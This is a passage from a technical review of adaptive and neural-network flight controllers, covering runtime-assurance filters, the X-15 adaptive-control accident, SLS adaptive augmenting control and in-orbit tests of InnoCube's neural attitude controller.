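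Shojaei's solution is to make the shield take account of adaptation and to give the controller a recovery deadline. A statistical method called split conformal prediction sets the deadline from test runs. Suppose that engineers record how long the controller takes to recover from 99 simulated faults, and sort the times from shortest to longest. If the next fault comes from the same source as those 99, its recovery time is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 possible places in the order. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being no longer than the 90th time on the list. For n runs and an accepted error rate α, the deadline is the recovery time in place

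⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. A controller that has not recovered by then is doing unusually badly, so the shield has good reason to step in. With this kind of deadline, Shojaei's controller stayed 94.5% autonomous, and the shield still caught failures to recover.

The calculation works for any distribution of recovery times, but it requires the next fault to come from the same distribution as the test faults. It also gives no finite deadline if too many runs never recover. At a recovery rate of 57–67%, only 56 to 66 of the 99 runs would recover, too few for any deadline to cover 90% of the runs.

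Waiting can be unsafe even with a deadline. If the spacecraft in the example carried a telescope that pointed within 12 degrees of the Sun, a 14-degree error could destroy the telescope before the deadline expired.

### Training under a safety filter

Engineers can also train the network with a safety filter running. Dunlap, Bennett and colleagues (2024) did this in *Run Time Assured Reinforcement Learning for Six Degree-of-Freedom Spacecraft Inspection*, using a simulated craft that controls both its path and its attitude while inspecting another spacecraft. Their filter enforces nine limits at once, covering position, velocity, attitude, temperature and power.

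The 12 kg craft can produce up to 1 newton of thrust along each axis, so ten seconds of full thrust along one axis would change its speed by 0.83 m/s. Dunlap and colleagues explored running the filter more often than the network, which shortens the time that an unsafe command can act. They trained the network with and without the filter and compared how much of the target each version inspected and how much fuel it used. Even without the filter, the network learned the task efficiently only when the researchers chose its inputs well.

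A network that trains under a filter may come to depend on it. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, tested for this in 880 networks trained to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft. They compared several combinations of filters and penalties, training ten networks for each from different random starting points. They then ran every trained network 100 times with the filter on and 100 times with it off, to see whether it did much worse without the filter, which would show that it had become dependent.

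The table shows their docking results for networks trained with proximal policy optimisation, a common learning algorithm. To succeed, the craft had to come within 20 metres of the target at no more than 0.2 m/s. In all six rows, the controller includes a switch that hands control to a backup. In some cases, the network also lost a little reward whenever the switch intervened.

| Docking task | How the switch checks safety | Penalty for interventions | Success with switch on | Success with switch off |
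|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions | Look-ahead | No | 92% | 34% |
| Two dimensions | Look-ahead | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Three dimensions | Look-ahead | No | 50% | 44% |
| Three dimensions | Look-ahead | Yes | 89% | 92% |
| Two dimensions | Stored safe set | No | 85% | 83% |
| Two dimensions | Stored safe set | Yes | 88% | 89% |

The same settings produced dependent networks from some random starting points and independent ones from others, so dependence was partly due to chance. The penalty made dependence less likely.

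The success rate may not show that the networks depend on the switch to limit their speed. In the fifth row, the networks docked almost as often with the switch off, but they broke a speed limit in an average of 155 out of 230 time steps. During training, the switch had kept the speed down and the networks had lost no reward when it intervened, so training did little to teach them to slow down. When training included a penalty for interventions, violations fell to about one in 700 steps.

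Hamilton and colleagues also tried replacing each unsafe command in the training data with the filter's correction. With the stored safe set in two dimensions, networks trained this way never docked, and the switch intervened at almost every step. Across the whole study, the most effective method used no filter in training, only a penalty for breaking a limit. This is practical in a simulator, where breaking a limit does no damage. A controller that has to learn in orbit needs the filter's protection, and Hamilton and colleagues found that combining a filter with a penalty works best in that case.

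A switch with a stored safe set gave the most consistent results. One suggested explanation is that the switch acts only at the last moment, so the network encounters more varied situations, while a filter that corrects commands gradually keeps it away from the edge of the safe set. Gradual correction can be better in flight, as it was in the braking example, where it revealed weak thrusters sooner.

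Other experiments support training with the filter that will be used later. In *FAITH* (2026), which studies control tasks outside spaceflight, the network performed worse when it did not train through its filter, because it did not learn to adapt to the filter's corrections. *Learning When to Act* (2026) removed both the filter and its penalty from a learned controller. One measure of deviation from the target roughly doubled for a pole balanced on a cart and tripled for a quadrotor drone. Because the experiment removed both together, it cannot separate their effects.

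These results are compatible with those of Hamilton and colleagues. Adapting to a filter can make a network perform better with that filter but worse when it is missing or wrong. Since a fault can make the filter wrong, engineers should know how the network behaves without the filter.

### Why a penalty does not enforce a limit

If a penalty in training works so well, a filter in flight might seem unnecessary. Yang and Ben-Larbi (2026), in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft Reorientation with Pointing Keep-Out Constraint*, tested this on a simulated spacecraft that had to turn towards a target without pointing its telescope at a bright object such as the Sun. At each step of 0.1 seconds, they reduced the network's reward by

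P = 10e^(−66m),

where m is the angle in radians between the telescope's direction and the edge of the forbidden zone. Inside the zone the penalty was 10. It was about 3 at one degree from the edge, and only 0.03 at five degrees.

The network entered the forbidden zone in 2.66% of 10,000 simulated turns. Pointing accurately at the target earns a reward of up to 10 per step, so a second inside the zone lowers the total reward about as much as arriving a second late. A network that maximises its total reward may therefore take a short cut through the zone. Violations can also occur because training left the network performing badly in some situations. A larger penalty would discourage violations but could not rule them out.

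Yang and Ben-Larbi then added a control barrier filter without retraining the network. With the filter, there were no violations in 10,000 runs, and the average turn took 28.5 seconds instead of 27.8. The true violation rate for this simulated vehicle is therefore below 0.03% with 95% confidence. But the vehicle had the same inertia as in training, met no disturbances and had no failed actuators.

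The filter calculates stopping distance much as in the braking example, with a constant μ in place of the available braking. Yang and Ben-Larbi also tried reducing μ from 0.0025 to 0.0001. This assumes 1/25 as much braking, so the spacecraft may approach only a fifth as fast at a given distance from the zone. With the lower μ, the average turn on this healthy spacecraft took 37.2 seconds, and the share of turns that did not settle in time rose from 0.22% to 0.70%.

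### Drones, air bearings and flight processors

Laboratory equipment adds real imperfections to those in the simulator, but each kind of test still leaves out part of spaceflight.

| Test | What is real | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Flight processor connected to a simulator | Timing and exchange of messages | Physical actuators, sensors and motion |
| Control board and wheels connected to a simulator | Hardware delays and interfaces | The spacecraft's physical response |
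| Air bearing | Rotation driven by real actuators | Weightlessness and, on many platforms, full rotation about every axis |
| Drones or robotic arms | Sensor noise and imperfect motion | Motion produced by spacecraft thrusters |
| Flat, low-friction floor | Contact and pushing between vehicles | Free movement in three dimensions |

*Space Processor Computation Time Analysis for Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance* (2024) examines how long networks and filters take to run on space processors. A small network needs little computing power. Yang and Ben-Larbi's network has 16 inputs, two layers of 256 units and three outputs, so each command takes about 70,000 multiplications. A processor performing only 10 million multiplications a second would take about 7 of the 100 milliseconds available. A filter's computing time is harder to predict because the filter has to solve an optimisation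 problem, and a look-ahead filter also has to simulate the backup controller.

Speed alone does not show that the controller works. Hobbs and colleagues note that traditional processor tests often feed the software recorded data, so its commands have no effect on what it receives next. They instead connected the processor to a simulator, so errors could build up as they would in flight. In their hardware tests, a real control board drove a set of reaction wheels while the simulator calculated the spacecraft's motion. They did not measure the force the actuators produced, so these tests could miss a fault that changed the real torque but not the signals reaching the simulator.

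Engineers can surround an air bearing with coils that imitate a planet's magnetic field to test magnetorquers too. According to *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* (2026), Abate and colleagues tested a guard that keeps a target in view on a ground platform called ASTROS. The guard calculates a region large enough to contain every motion its model allows, and relies on a backup controller. Its guarantee requires accurate dynamics, known limits on disturbances and actuators, and a verified set of states in which the backup works. The estimator's measure of uncertainty does not provide the required limit on disturbances.

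Gravity remains a problem on an air bearing. If a 100 kg platform's centre of mass is 0.1 mm to one side of the pivot, gravity produces a torque of about 0.10 newton-metres. That equals the full torque of the actuator in the earlier example, so a small imbalance could look like a fault or hide one.

Drones and robotic arms usually copy the path of a simulated spacecraft at a smaller scale. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, 1,000 metres in orbit becomes one metre in the laboratory, and an hour becomes a minute. At that scale, a one-centimetre error in the drone's position corresponds to a ten-metre error in orbit, which makes this a demanding test of whether a controller tolerates noise.

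In *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection*, Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024) used drones, which imitated the motion of inspecting spacecraft, to test a trained network and a filter that limited position and velocity. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (2025) covers the wider programme at the Air Force Research Laboratory. A drone's rotors move it and also hold it up against gravity. Engineers can program the drone to move as if a spacecraft thruster were weak, but the test then reproduces their model of the fault, not the physical failure.

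### Faults that somebody chose

In every fault test described here, the experimenters chose the faults and so had anticipated them. Shojaei's tests outside the trained range come closest to unanticipated conditions, but even those used faults that the simulator could represent.

A new kind of fault can mislead a controller that infers faults from motion. Suppose that a computer problem delays every torque by two seconds but leaves its strength and direction unchanged. If the command rises and falls smoothly with a period of P seconds, the earlier formula gives, over whole cycles,

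b̂ = cos(4π/P).

With a period of 40 seconds, b̂ is 0.95 and the actuator looks almost healthy, but with a period of four seconds, b̂ is −1, the same as for a reversed actuator. Reversing the commands would compensate for the delay during the rapid movements but would make slow corrections act in the wrong direction. Rapid motor adaptation uses a trained network instead of this formula, but it could also mistake a delay for a reversal if its training included only changes in strength and direction.

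Rushby's *Certification for Adaptive Controls* describes a similar difficulty with damaged aircraft. Every adaptive controller relies on assumptions about the damage. Certification within those assumptions is conceptually a standard problem, but outside them simulation provides only weak assurance. Rushby considers it almost impossible to state useful assumptions, because damage could affect any part of a flight surface, and a broken piece might have come off cleanly or still be flapping.

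A separate team could choose the test faults and keep them secret from the controller's designers, so that the designers could not train the controller for those particular tests. However, the tests would still include only faults that someone had thought of and could reproduce.

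## Flight tests of adaptive control on aircraft and rockets

A flight test exposes an adaptive controller to turbulence, vibration and electrical problems that nobody chose in advance. Aircraft have served as stand-ins for rockets and spacecraft because a pilot or a proven controller can take over when an experiment goes wrong, and because the aircraft usually returns for engineers to examine. An aircraft can also repeat a manoeuvre with the adaptation switched on and then off. Small sounding rockets are a closer match, but Refractor's *NASA uses F/A-18 to test Space Launch System* points out that each test uses up a vehicle.

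### How the X-15 set its gains

The X-15 was a rocket plane that NASA and the US Air Force flew from 1959 to 1968. A B-52 bomber released it at about 14 km, and it climbed as high as 108 km. The air there is too thin for tail surfaces to work, so small jets turned the plane, as on a spacecraft. A gain that suits thin air is far too high in dense air, so one of the three X-15s carried the MH-96, an adaptive controller built by Honeywell. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes the controller's 65 flights.

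The MH-96 compared the aircraft's rotation rate with the rate that a simple model would produce from the same stick movement. It multiplied the difference by a variable gain and sent the result to the control surfaces. A higher gain made the aircraft follow the model more closely, so the MH-96 kept the gain as high as it could without making the aircraft unstable. Near that limit a control loop starts to oscillate slightly, and the MH-96 used the oscillation as its measurement. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, reconstruct the rule. A circuit filters the controller's output δ to keep only the frequencies at which instability would appear, and the gain then depends on

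y = |filtered δ| − k_set,

where k_set is the largest acceptable oscillation. The gain falls when y is positive and rises when it is negative.

This rule needs no model of the aircraft's aerodynamics. In a simulator, the MH-96 gave acceptable handling even when engineers made the simulated aircraft too unstable for pilots to fly unaided. In flight, pilots rated it about the same as the fixed-gain system in the other two X-15s, except in thin air, where the MH-96 damped unwanted motion better.

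The system's weakness was its oscillation signal. Electrical noise, turbulence and sharp stick movements could all lower the gain when the pilot most needed it to be high. Slack in the mechanical linkage hid small oscillations, so the gain rose past the stability limit and the controls shook once the motion was large enough to take up the slack. Very large commands saturated the electronics, which also hid the oscillation and let the gain rise.

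The tail surfaces could move at only about 26 degrees per second. A command that swings five degrees either way once a second needs a peak rate of 2π × 5 ≈ 31 degrees per second, so the surfaces fall behind, and the added lag can destabilise the loop. The same surfaces controlled both pitch and roll. On two flights, pitch commands used all the available movement, and the pilot briefly lost roll control.

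### The accident of November 1967

On 15 November 1967, an X-15 with the MH-96 adaptive controller broke up in flight, killing its pilot, Michael Adams. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) calls this the only aerospace flight accident to have killed crew on a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

The trouble began in a wingtip experiment, whose commercial motor had a high-voltage component that, according to NASA (2015), the designers did not know about. The experiment had flown on an X-15 at lower altitudes without incident. On this flight, the motor began to arc in the thin air at about 27 km, a minute after release, and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes. Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft* reports that the disturbance disabled the motors of the jet control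 system and affected the inertial computer.

Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct what followed almost to the second in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. Adams rocked the wings for an experiment and exceeded the planned bank angles, and the nose began to drift slowly to the right. Adams then took manual control of the jets using an attitude instrument, apparently reading it as if it were in its normal mode when it was set to a rarely used one. Ground controllers had noticed erratic data but kept telling Adams that the flight looked good. The aircraft entered a spin at about 70 km, close to Mach 5.

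The aircraft came out of the spin after three turns, upside down and diving. Seven seconds later the MH-96 began to oscillate, driving the tail surfaces back and forth at their maximum rate. The aircraft broke up 17 seconds after that. The air is roughly twelve times as dense at about 20 km, where the aircraft broke up, as at 36 km, where the spin ended. If its speed had stayed constant, the correct gain would have fallen to about a twelfth of its value in those 24 seconds.

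The adaptive system therefore did not start the accident, but it probably removed the last chance of surviving it. Barshi and colleagues attribute the destruction of the aircraft to loads from the oscillation. They think Adams would probably have prevented the oscillation by disengaging the MH-96 when he took manual control, as the procedure required, but he apparently forgot. They also think the flight could very likely have been saved if ground control had aborted it when the first malfunctions appeared. The MH-96 may also have contributed earlier, because it switched on the jets based on its gain, which electrical noise could lower.

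The MH-96 was already known to oscillate near its maximum gain, but engineers had treated this as harmless. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) combines reconstructed flight data with simulation and analysis of the control system. Its methods include the describing function, a classical approximation that predicts when a nonlinear loop will oscillate and how strongly. Orr told NASA that designers who relied on simulation alone might not have found this case.

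### Would a modern adaptive law have saved it?

Dydek and colleagues argue that a modern adaptive controller would have coped with the electrical disturbance. They simulated the disturbance as an 80% loss of effectiveness in one of the two tail surfaces, 80 seconds into the flight. With the reconstructed MH-96, the simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off heading, left its planned path near the top of the climb, and fell into a spin with its gains oscillating. With the modern controller, it completed the flight despite the same failure. That controller resembles the attitude laws with stability proofs described earlier, and it bounds its parameters and allows for actuator saturation.

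This is good evidence that the newer controller better handles a large, lasting loss of actuator strength, but much weaker evidence about the accident. The real disturbance lasted less than three minutes, and the findings of Barshi and colleagues do not include a tail surface that permanently lost most of its effect. The simulation did not reproduce the excessive wing-rocking or the recovery from the spin. It also used a simple automatic loop in place of the pilot, so it could not include the misread instrument.

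The comparison also changed several things at once. The new controller measured more of the aircraft's motion than the MH-96 did, and added its adaptive part to a well-designed conventional controller with gains for ten flight conditions. Without a run of that conventional controller alone, nobody can tell how much adaptation contributed to saving the simulated aircraft. Dydek and colleagues nevertheless conclude that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have been safe with the new design, a claim far broader than one simulated failure can support. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010), by the same researchers, describes its reconstruction more cautiously, as an account of how events "might have led to" the crash.

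### Neural networks on a modified F-15

In the mid-2000s NASA flew a modified F-15 fighter with a neural network that learned in flight. A conventional controller calculated the control-surface movements needed to follow a reference model, and the network learned only a correction to add to them. Its weights changed whenever the aircraft deviated from the reference model.

NASA used software to simulate two kinds of failure, and the crew could cancel either one. One froze half of the horizontal tail, so pitching the aircraft also rolled it. With learning switched on, the pitch response generally improved, but pilots flying in formation tended to set off oscillations in roll as they corrected their position. The other failure changed the movement of the canards, small surfaces ahead of the wings, and made the aircraft less stable in pitch. Learning improved the stability margins and made the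 aircraft follow the reference model more closely. However, the weights kept changing as long as the pilot kept manoeuvring, so the controller never settled into a version that engineers could examine.

A "floating limiter" let the network's correction change freely only within a narrow window. If the correction stayed at an edge, the window moved in that direction at a slow, fixed rate, and if this continued for too long, the software switched the network off. For example, if the window extends one unit either way and moves at half a unit per second, a sudden extreme correction is limited to one unit at first and three after four seconds, which gives the pilot time to react. But if a real failure requires a correction of five units, the full correction is not available for eight seconds.

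### One bounded gain on the Space Launch System

NASA's Space Launch System (SLS), the rocket for the Artemis Moon missions, adapts much less. Its conventional controller has gains that engineers set before launch, and adaptive augmenting control multiplies the resulting command by a factor k in each axis. VanZwieten, Wall and colleagues (2023), in *Path to First Flight of Adaptive Augmenting Control*, explain how the factor changes. In simplified form, and away from its limits, it obeys

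(1/c) k′ = K_e y_e − K_s y_s − (k − 1),

where c sets the speed of adaptation and K_e and K_s are constants.

The signal y_e raises the gain when the rocket responds differently from a reference model, for example too sluggishly. The signal y_s lowers the gain when the steering command shows rapid activity, which can come from a bending structure, sloshing fuel or an actuator at its rate limit. The designers took this idea from the adaptive controllers of the early 1960s, including the X-15's. The last term pulls k back to 1, where the conventional controller works alone.

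With c = 0.2 per second, a value chosen only for illustration, a sluggish response that holds K_e y_e at 0.6 raises the gain from 1 to 1.38 in five seconds and eventually to 1.6. If strong vibration then brings K_s y_s to 0.9 while K_e y_e stays at 0.6, the gain falls toward 0.7. If both signals instead drop to zero when the gain is 1.6, the gain falls to 1.08 in ten seconds.

This return is a form of leakage, the fix for parameter drift described earlier. The gain can stay at 1.6 only while enough mismatch remains to hold it there, so the controller can reduce the effect of a lasting fault but not eliminate it.

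In the early SLS version, the gain could range from 0.5 to 2. These bounds match a common rule that a rocket's control loop should remain stable if its gain doubles or halves. Any constant gain in the range should therefore be safe on a rocket that meets the rule. A varying gain can destabilise a loop that is stable at every constant value, so NASA's engineers checked the effect of varying the gain separately, using a mathematical test called the circle criterion. The version that flew on Artemis I has limits of the same kind.

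### Checking a controller that rarely acts

VanZwieten and colleagues list three rockets that a feature of this kind might have saved. One was a Conestoga in 1995, whose designers had used the wrong frequency for a bending motion. The controller and the bending structure fed each other's oscillation, the steering system used up its hydraulic fluid, and the rocket lost control. Lowering the gain might have stopped the oscillation, but this is a judgement made in hindsight, not a test result.

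The adaptive part of the SLS controller was hard to test because the conventional part already worked well. In standard simulations with randomly varied conditions, the conventional part handled every case, and the adaptive gain hardly changed. Those runs showed that adaptation did no harm but gave little evidence of whether it helped. Engineers therefore designed "stressing cases" to push the rocket well outside its expected range. In simulation, the adaptive gain let the rocket tolerate an average of 5 decibels more gain error, a factor of about 1.8, before it became unstable.

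They proved stability for a modified version of the part that raises the gain and returns it to 1, then changed the flight software to match that version. They knew of no stability proof for the part that lowers the gain, and analysed it with describing functions, the method used to explain the X-15's oscillation. The assessment took two years, even though the controller adapts only one multiplier per axis.

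### An F/A-18 that flew like a rocket

In 2013 NASA put the SLS software in control of an F/A-18 fighter. A rocket of that size turns much more slowly than a fighter, so another controller adjusted the aircraft's response. If the aircraft's pitch acceleration is f + gu, where u is the surface command, and the simulated rocket's would be a, the controller chooses

u = (a − f)/g.

The aircraft then pitches as the rocket would, and the SLS software steers it. The result depends on how well the engineers know f and g.

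The F/A-18 flew 95 rocket-like trajectories. AmericaSpace's *NASA F/A-18 Hornets Conduct Vital Testing for SLS Flight Control System* (2013) describes an early campaign of five flights. Avgeekery's *F-18s Help Develop Flight Control System for New Deep Space Rocket* quotes a NASA engineer on 20 test cases with abnormal conditions, such as gusts or more thrust than expected. NASA also simulated sloshing propellant. Other flights tested whether the adaptive gain would interfere with a pilot steering by hand.

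In most of these tests, the aircraft's motion was real, but the rocket and its faults were simulated. In one experiment, however, the engineers made a natural vibration of the F/A-18's own structure unstable and excited it in flight, and the adaptive controller suppressed it. This is the strongest flight evidence for the part of the law that lowers the gain, because the vibration was physical and would have grown without the gain reduction. But the engineers had chosen the vibration and knew which frequencies to look for.

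### What the gain did on Artemis I

SLS first flew on 16 November 2022, without a crew, and the adaptive controller was active until the main engines shut down. VanZwieten and colleagues report that the gain stayed within 10% of 1 throughout the ascent, except in yaw between 110 and 130 seconds after launch, when the two solid boosters were burning out and their thrust was uneven. The engineers had expected the gain to respond then, and it stayed well within the range from their simulations.

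The gain was also more active in roll than the simulations had predicted. Later analysis suggested that friction in the bearings on which the engines swivel was the cause, and simulations that included this friction showed similar activity. The friction did not endanger the flight, but it is an example of a controller responding to something its standard simulation left out.

Artemis I is good evidence that the adaptive gain can fly on a healthy rocket without causing problems. Because the rocket never needed saving, the flight could not show that adaptation would save a failing one. Evidence for that still comes from simulation and F/A-18 flights.

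### Learning a controller during the flight

A controller on a Cessna Citation II business jet had far more freedom. Konatala, Milz and colleagues (2024), in *Flight Testing Reinforcement-Learning-Based Online Adaptive Flight Control Laws on CS-25-Class Aircraft*, gave it no model of the aircraft and no training before the flight. For the first 20 to 25 seconds of a trial, the software moved the control surfaces in a set pattern and fitted a simple model of what happened. For one axis, the model is roughly

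change in rotation rate = F × (previous change) + G × (change in command).

The software then used the model to compute commands that would reduce future tracking error. It controlled either pitch or roll in each trial and retained nothing between trials.

| Learning method | Trials | Unsuccessful |
|---|---|---|
| Learn a model, train the controller, then fix both | 10 | 5 |
| Keep learning throughout the trial | 11 | 0 |

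In two of the unsuccessful trials, the software estimated model parameters with the wrong sign. If Ĝ is negative when G is positive, the software moves the surface the wrong way when correcting an error. Learning therefore had the same effect as a reversed actuator, even though the aircraft was healthy. The experiment could continue because the aircraft had other controls and a crew.

The 11 successes in a row are encouraging, but they would be compatible with a failure rate of 24% even if they were independent trials of the same controller. Most of them also came after the researchers had improved the test signals and the length of the learning phase, so the table does not show that continuous learning alone led to the successes.

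Three of these trials were flown with the landing gear or flaps extended, which changes how the aircraft responds. The controller learned to fly each configuration, with slight oscillation at the largest flap setting. Because it started learning afresh each time, these trials tested whether it could learn to fly a changed aircraft, but not whether it could cope with a sudden change. *Verification & Validation (V&V) of Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control* (Konatala, Müller and colleagues, 2024) lists turbulence and engine failure among the untested conditions.

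### What carries over to spacecraft

The X-15's problem with shared control surfaces also applies to spacecraft. Engineers often mount reaction wheels at an angle, so each wheel contributes to rotation about several axes. A large turn about one axis can then use up torque that the spacecraft needs to stay steady about another. An adaptive controller that raises its gain in response makes the shortage worse.

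Other lessons transfer less well to spacecraft. The MH-96 found its gain by keeping the aircraft close to oscillation, which on a spacecraft would waste propellant or wear out the reaction wheels. A spacecraft also lacks the air that usually helps damp an aircraft's rotation, so it keeps turning until something stops it. But the force of the air also tore the X-15 apart. Without that force, a satellite in orbit has more time before a bad rotation does damage.

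That extra time could make a learning phase like the Citation's feasible. For the earlier axis, with an inertia of 10 kg m² and a torque of 0.10 newton-metres, twenty seconds of full torque in one direction would turn the spacecraft through 115 degrees and leave it spinning at 11 degrees per second. With 1% of the torque, it would turn through only about one degree, and alternating pulses would reduce this further. However, the sensors might not be able to distinguish such a small motion from noise.

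Aircraft tests also rely on people as the final safeguard, but an orbiting spacecraft has no one to step in when it is out of contact. On the X-15 that safeguard failed, because Adams left the adaptive system on and ground controllers did not stop the flight. A spacecraft would need an automatic switch to turn off the adaptation, with a trigger that still works after a fault.

The SLS flights support a narrower kind of adaptation than many unanticipated faults require. The table shows the early SLS bounds applied to a damaged actuator on a spacecraft.

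| What the actuator delivers | Factor needed to restore it | Best factor between 0.5 and 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of the command | 1.25 | 1.25 | Full response |
| 50% | 2 | 2 | Full response |
| 25% | 4 | 2 | Half the response |
| 100%, reversed | −1 | 0.5 | Still reversed, at half strength |

Even the first two rows hold only if the adaptive law settles on the right factor and the actuator has torque to spare. No factor can restart a failed wheel or replace it with pressure from sunlight, as the Kepler telescope's operators did. But engineers can test a bounded gain at both limits and many values between, whereas they cannot list in advance every controller a learning system might produce.

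A network that learns a limited correction, like the one on the F-15, falls between the two. The limit on the correction determines which faults the network can handle. If an actuator is reversed, for example, the network has to add −2u to the conventional controller's command u to restore the intended torque. If engineers limit the correction to half the size of u, the actuator will still push the wrong way at half strength, however well the network has learned.

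## Trained neural network controllers tested in orbit

By mid-2026, three teams had let neural networks steer free-flying vehicles in orbit: a robot inside the International Space Station and two small satellites. The teams trained all the networks in simulation on the ground, then froze them. The flights tested whether training in simulation carries over to real hardware in space. A controller that learns in orbit would also rely on this at the start. The flights also tested the onboard guards that such a controller would need, though to very different degrees.

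### InnoCube's first turn

InnoCube, a 4.2 kg satellite that the University of Würzburg developed with the Technical University of Berlin, reached orbit in January 2025. *LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann et al., 2025) describes the neural network that later controlled its attitude. Once a second, the network receives 39 numbers, including the errors in attitude and rotation rate, the wheel speeds and the magnetic field, and commands a torque from each of three reaction wheels. Most of the inputs are pairs of current measurements and measurements from a second earlier, and the network also receives its last command. In principle, it can infer from these how the satellite responded.

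The training simulator varied each of the satellite's moments of inertia by up to 15%, along with its orbit and sensor errors. The team based the sensor errors on measurements from a ground twin in a vacuum chamber. After launch, telemetry showed that InnoCube was unexpectedly magnetic, so the Earth's field tended to turn it like a compass needle. One set of coils could cancel only about three quarters of this magnetism on the worst axis, and the shortfall was just within the 25% error that the final round of training covered.

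The original design had a second network to control the coils. InnoCube's wheels are unreliable between −350 and 350 rpm, and the coils were supposed to keep them near 500 rpm in either direction. That takes more than 2,000 seconds, but the first tests had to fit into a ground station pass of at most 12 minutes, so the team flew the wheel network alone. The wheels therefore started from rest, within the unreliable range.

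The operators also tightened the safety limits after launch. In training, the wheels could reach 16,400 rpm and change speed by up to 336 rpm per second. For the first test, the flight software limited commanded speed changes to 50 rpm per second and capped two wheels at 1,000 rpm and the third at 500 rpm. The network had never trained with these limits, but on 30 October 2025 it turned the satellite through about 149°, came within 1° of the target on all axes after 114 seconds, and stayed there for the remaining 276 seconds of the test.

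A new limit of 20° per second on the satellite's rotation was a bigger problem. Exceeding it would shut the controller down, and the network had not been trained to stay below it. Djebko and colleagues retrained the network on the ground for a billion simulated steps, penalizing rotation faster than 10° per second and abrupt changes in commands. The retrained version was flying by 8 December.

### Thirteen turns with unreliable wheels

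The retrained network turned the satellite thirteen times in two sessions that December. In one session, the satellite made an initial turn from wherever it was pointing, then made the same 120° turn six times. In the other, it made six different turns, some of about 180°. Each time, it came within 1° of the target on all axes in 44 to 124 seconds and stayed there for at least 15 seconds. Even if the turns were independent trials, thirteen successes would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 21%.

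The repeated turn took 44 seconds on one attempt and 96 on another, probably in large part because of the wheels. After the software switched them on, each wheel could take up to about 20 seconds to respond, independently of the others. On 13 December the satellite was already rotating at 6° per second when a turn began. The z wheel responded first, then y, then x, and the satellite still settled within 58 seconds. On 8 December, twice in a row, the x wheel did not respond to commands for several seconds near zero speed and then suddenly sped up. The network could not hold the target attitude while this lasted, and the turn took 132 seconds. Another time, a wheel's measured speed jumped by about 185 rpm although the satellite's motion did not change.

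The simulator modelled none of this behaviour, and Djebko and colleagues deliberately left it uncorrected to see whether the network could handle it. The network could recover without diagnosing the dead wheel, because the pointing error remains while the wheel is dead. A controller that responds to the error therefore keeps commanding torque, and the turn resumes when the wheel starts. A classical controller with fixed gains does the same. A wheel that stayed dead would have been a much harder test, because InnoCube has only one wheel per axis.

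The 1° figure is also relative to the satellite's own estimate of its attitude, which may differ from its true attitude. InnoCube has no star tracker, and during these tests it calculated its attitude only by adding up gyroscope readings. If a gyroscope has an uncorrected error of 0.02° per second, the satellite can drift by 2° in 100 seconds while its telemetry shows no error. This matters little for a test of the controller, but the results do not show that InnoCube can point accurately enough for a telescope.

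### A comparison with an untuned controller

InnoCube's standard controller uses fixed gains to compute a torque from the current pointing error and rotation rate. On the same two lists of turns, it met the 1° standard in only five of thirteen turns. Djebko and colleagues caution that it was not fully tuned, and they leave a comparison of the two controllers at their best to future work. The original mission did not need 1° accuracy, since its strictest requirement was to point within 17°.

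The standard controller may have stopped short because the torque it commanded was too small for the wheels to deliver. With its published gains, it commands about 7 millionths of a newton-metre for a 1° error about the satellite's long axis, z. The smallest torque a wheel can deliver is about 15 millionths, so the wheel may not respond until the error exceeds roughly 2.2°. In one of the five successful turns, the error about one axis later grew to 2.6°.

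If this explanation is right, a higher gain about z would close much of the gap without any learning. The comparison shows the network was good enough to replace InnoCube's existing controller, but it is weak evidence that networks control satellites better than classical methods do.

### The Safety Cage

Before the tests, the InnoCube team analysed how an experimental controller could endanger the satellite. Fast rotation was the main concern, because it could bend the four flexible antenna rods, interrupt communication and reduce solar power. The wheels could spin the satellite too fast during a turn or when they lost power afterwards, and wrong commands to the coils could have the same effect. The controller might also leave the satellite oriented so that its antenna could not communicate with the ground. A faulty network file could crash the software, so the satellite never loads an uploaded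 network automatically at startup.

The Safety Cage is the team's runtime assurance system, based on a design recommended in a European handbook on machine learning. It has two parts. Fixed limits in the software cap the wheels' speed and torque, whatever the controller commands. A separate monitor runs alongside the controller and compares telemetry, including the rotation rate, with limits that operators set. If the satellite exceeds any of these limits, the monitor disables the controller and puts the attitude system into an idle state, in which it issues no commands. Some time later the wheels switch off, and operators must reset the system before the next experiment.

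The effect of a wheel-speed cap follows from conservation of angular momentum. If the satellite and the wheel both start at rest, then

body rate = (wheel inertia × wheel speed) / body inertia.

Each wheel has an inertia of 5.68 × 10⁻⁵ kg m². The satellite's inertia is 0.0428 kg m² about x and 0.00985 kg m² about z, so a slower wheel can still turn the satellite faster about z than about x. The operators relaxed the caps shortly after setting them, so there are two cases for each axis.

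| Axis | Wheel-speed cap | Fastest rotation from rest |
|---|---|---|
| x, original cap | 1,000 rpm | 8° per second |
| x, relaxed cap | 1,500 rpm | 12° per second |
| z, original cap | 500 rpm | 17° per second |
| z, relaxed cap | 700 rpm | 24° per second |

Under the original caps, a satellite starting from rest stayed below 20° per second about either axis. The relaxed cap allows faster rotation about z, so the monitor is necessary. A z cap of about 570 rpm would have been low enough, but only for a satellite starting from rest. If the wheel is turning at 700 rpm in one direction and reverses to 700 rpm in the other, the satellite's rate changes by 48° per second.

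The monitor cannot limit the satellite's rotation rate to exactly 20° per second. At the relaxed torque limit of 100 rpm per second, the z wheel increases that rate by about 3.5° per second every second. From rest, the satellite would pass 20° per second after 5.8 seconds, and the wheel would reach its speed cap after 7 seconds. If the monitor checks once a second, it might not act until the satellite is rotating at over 23° per second.

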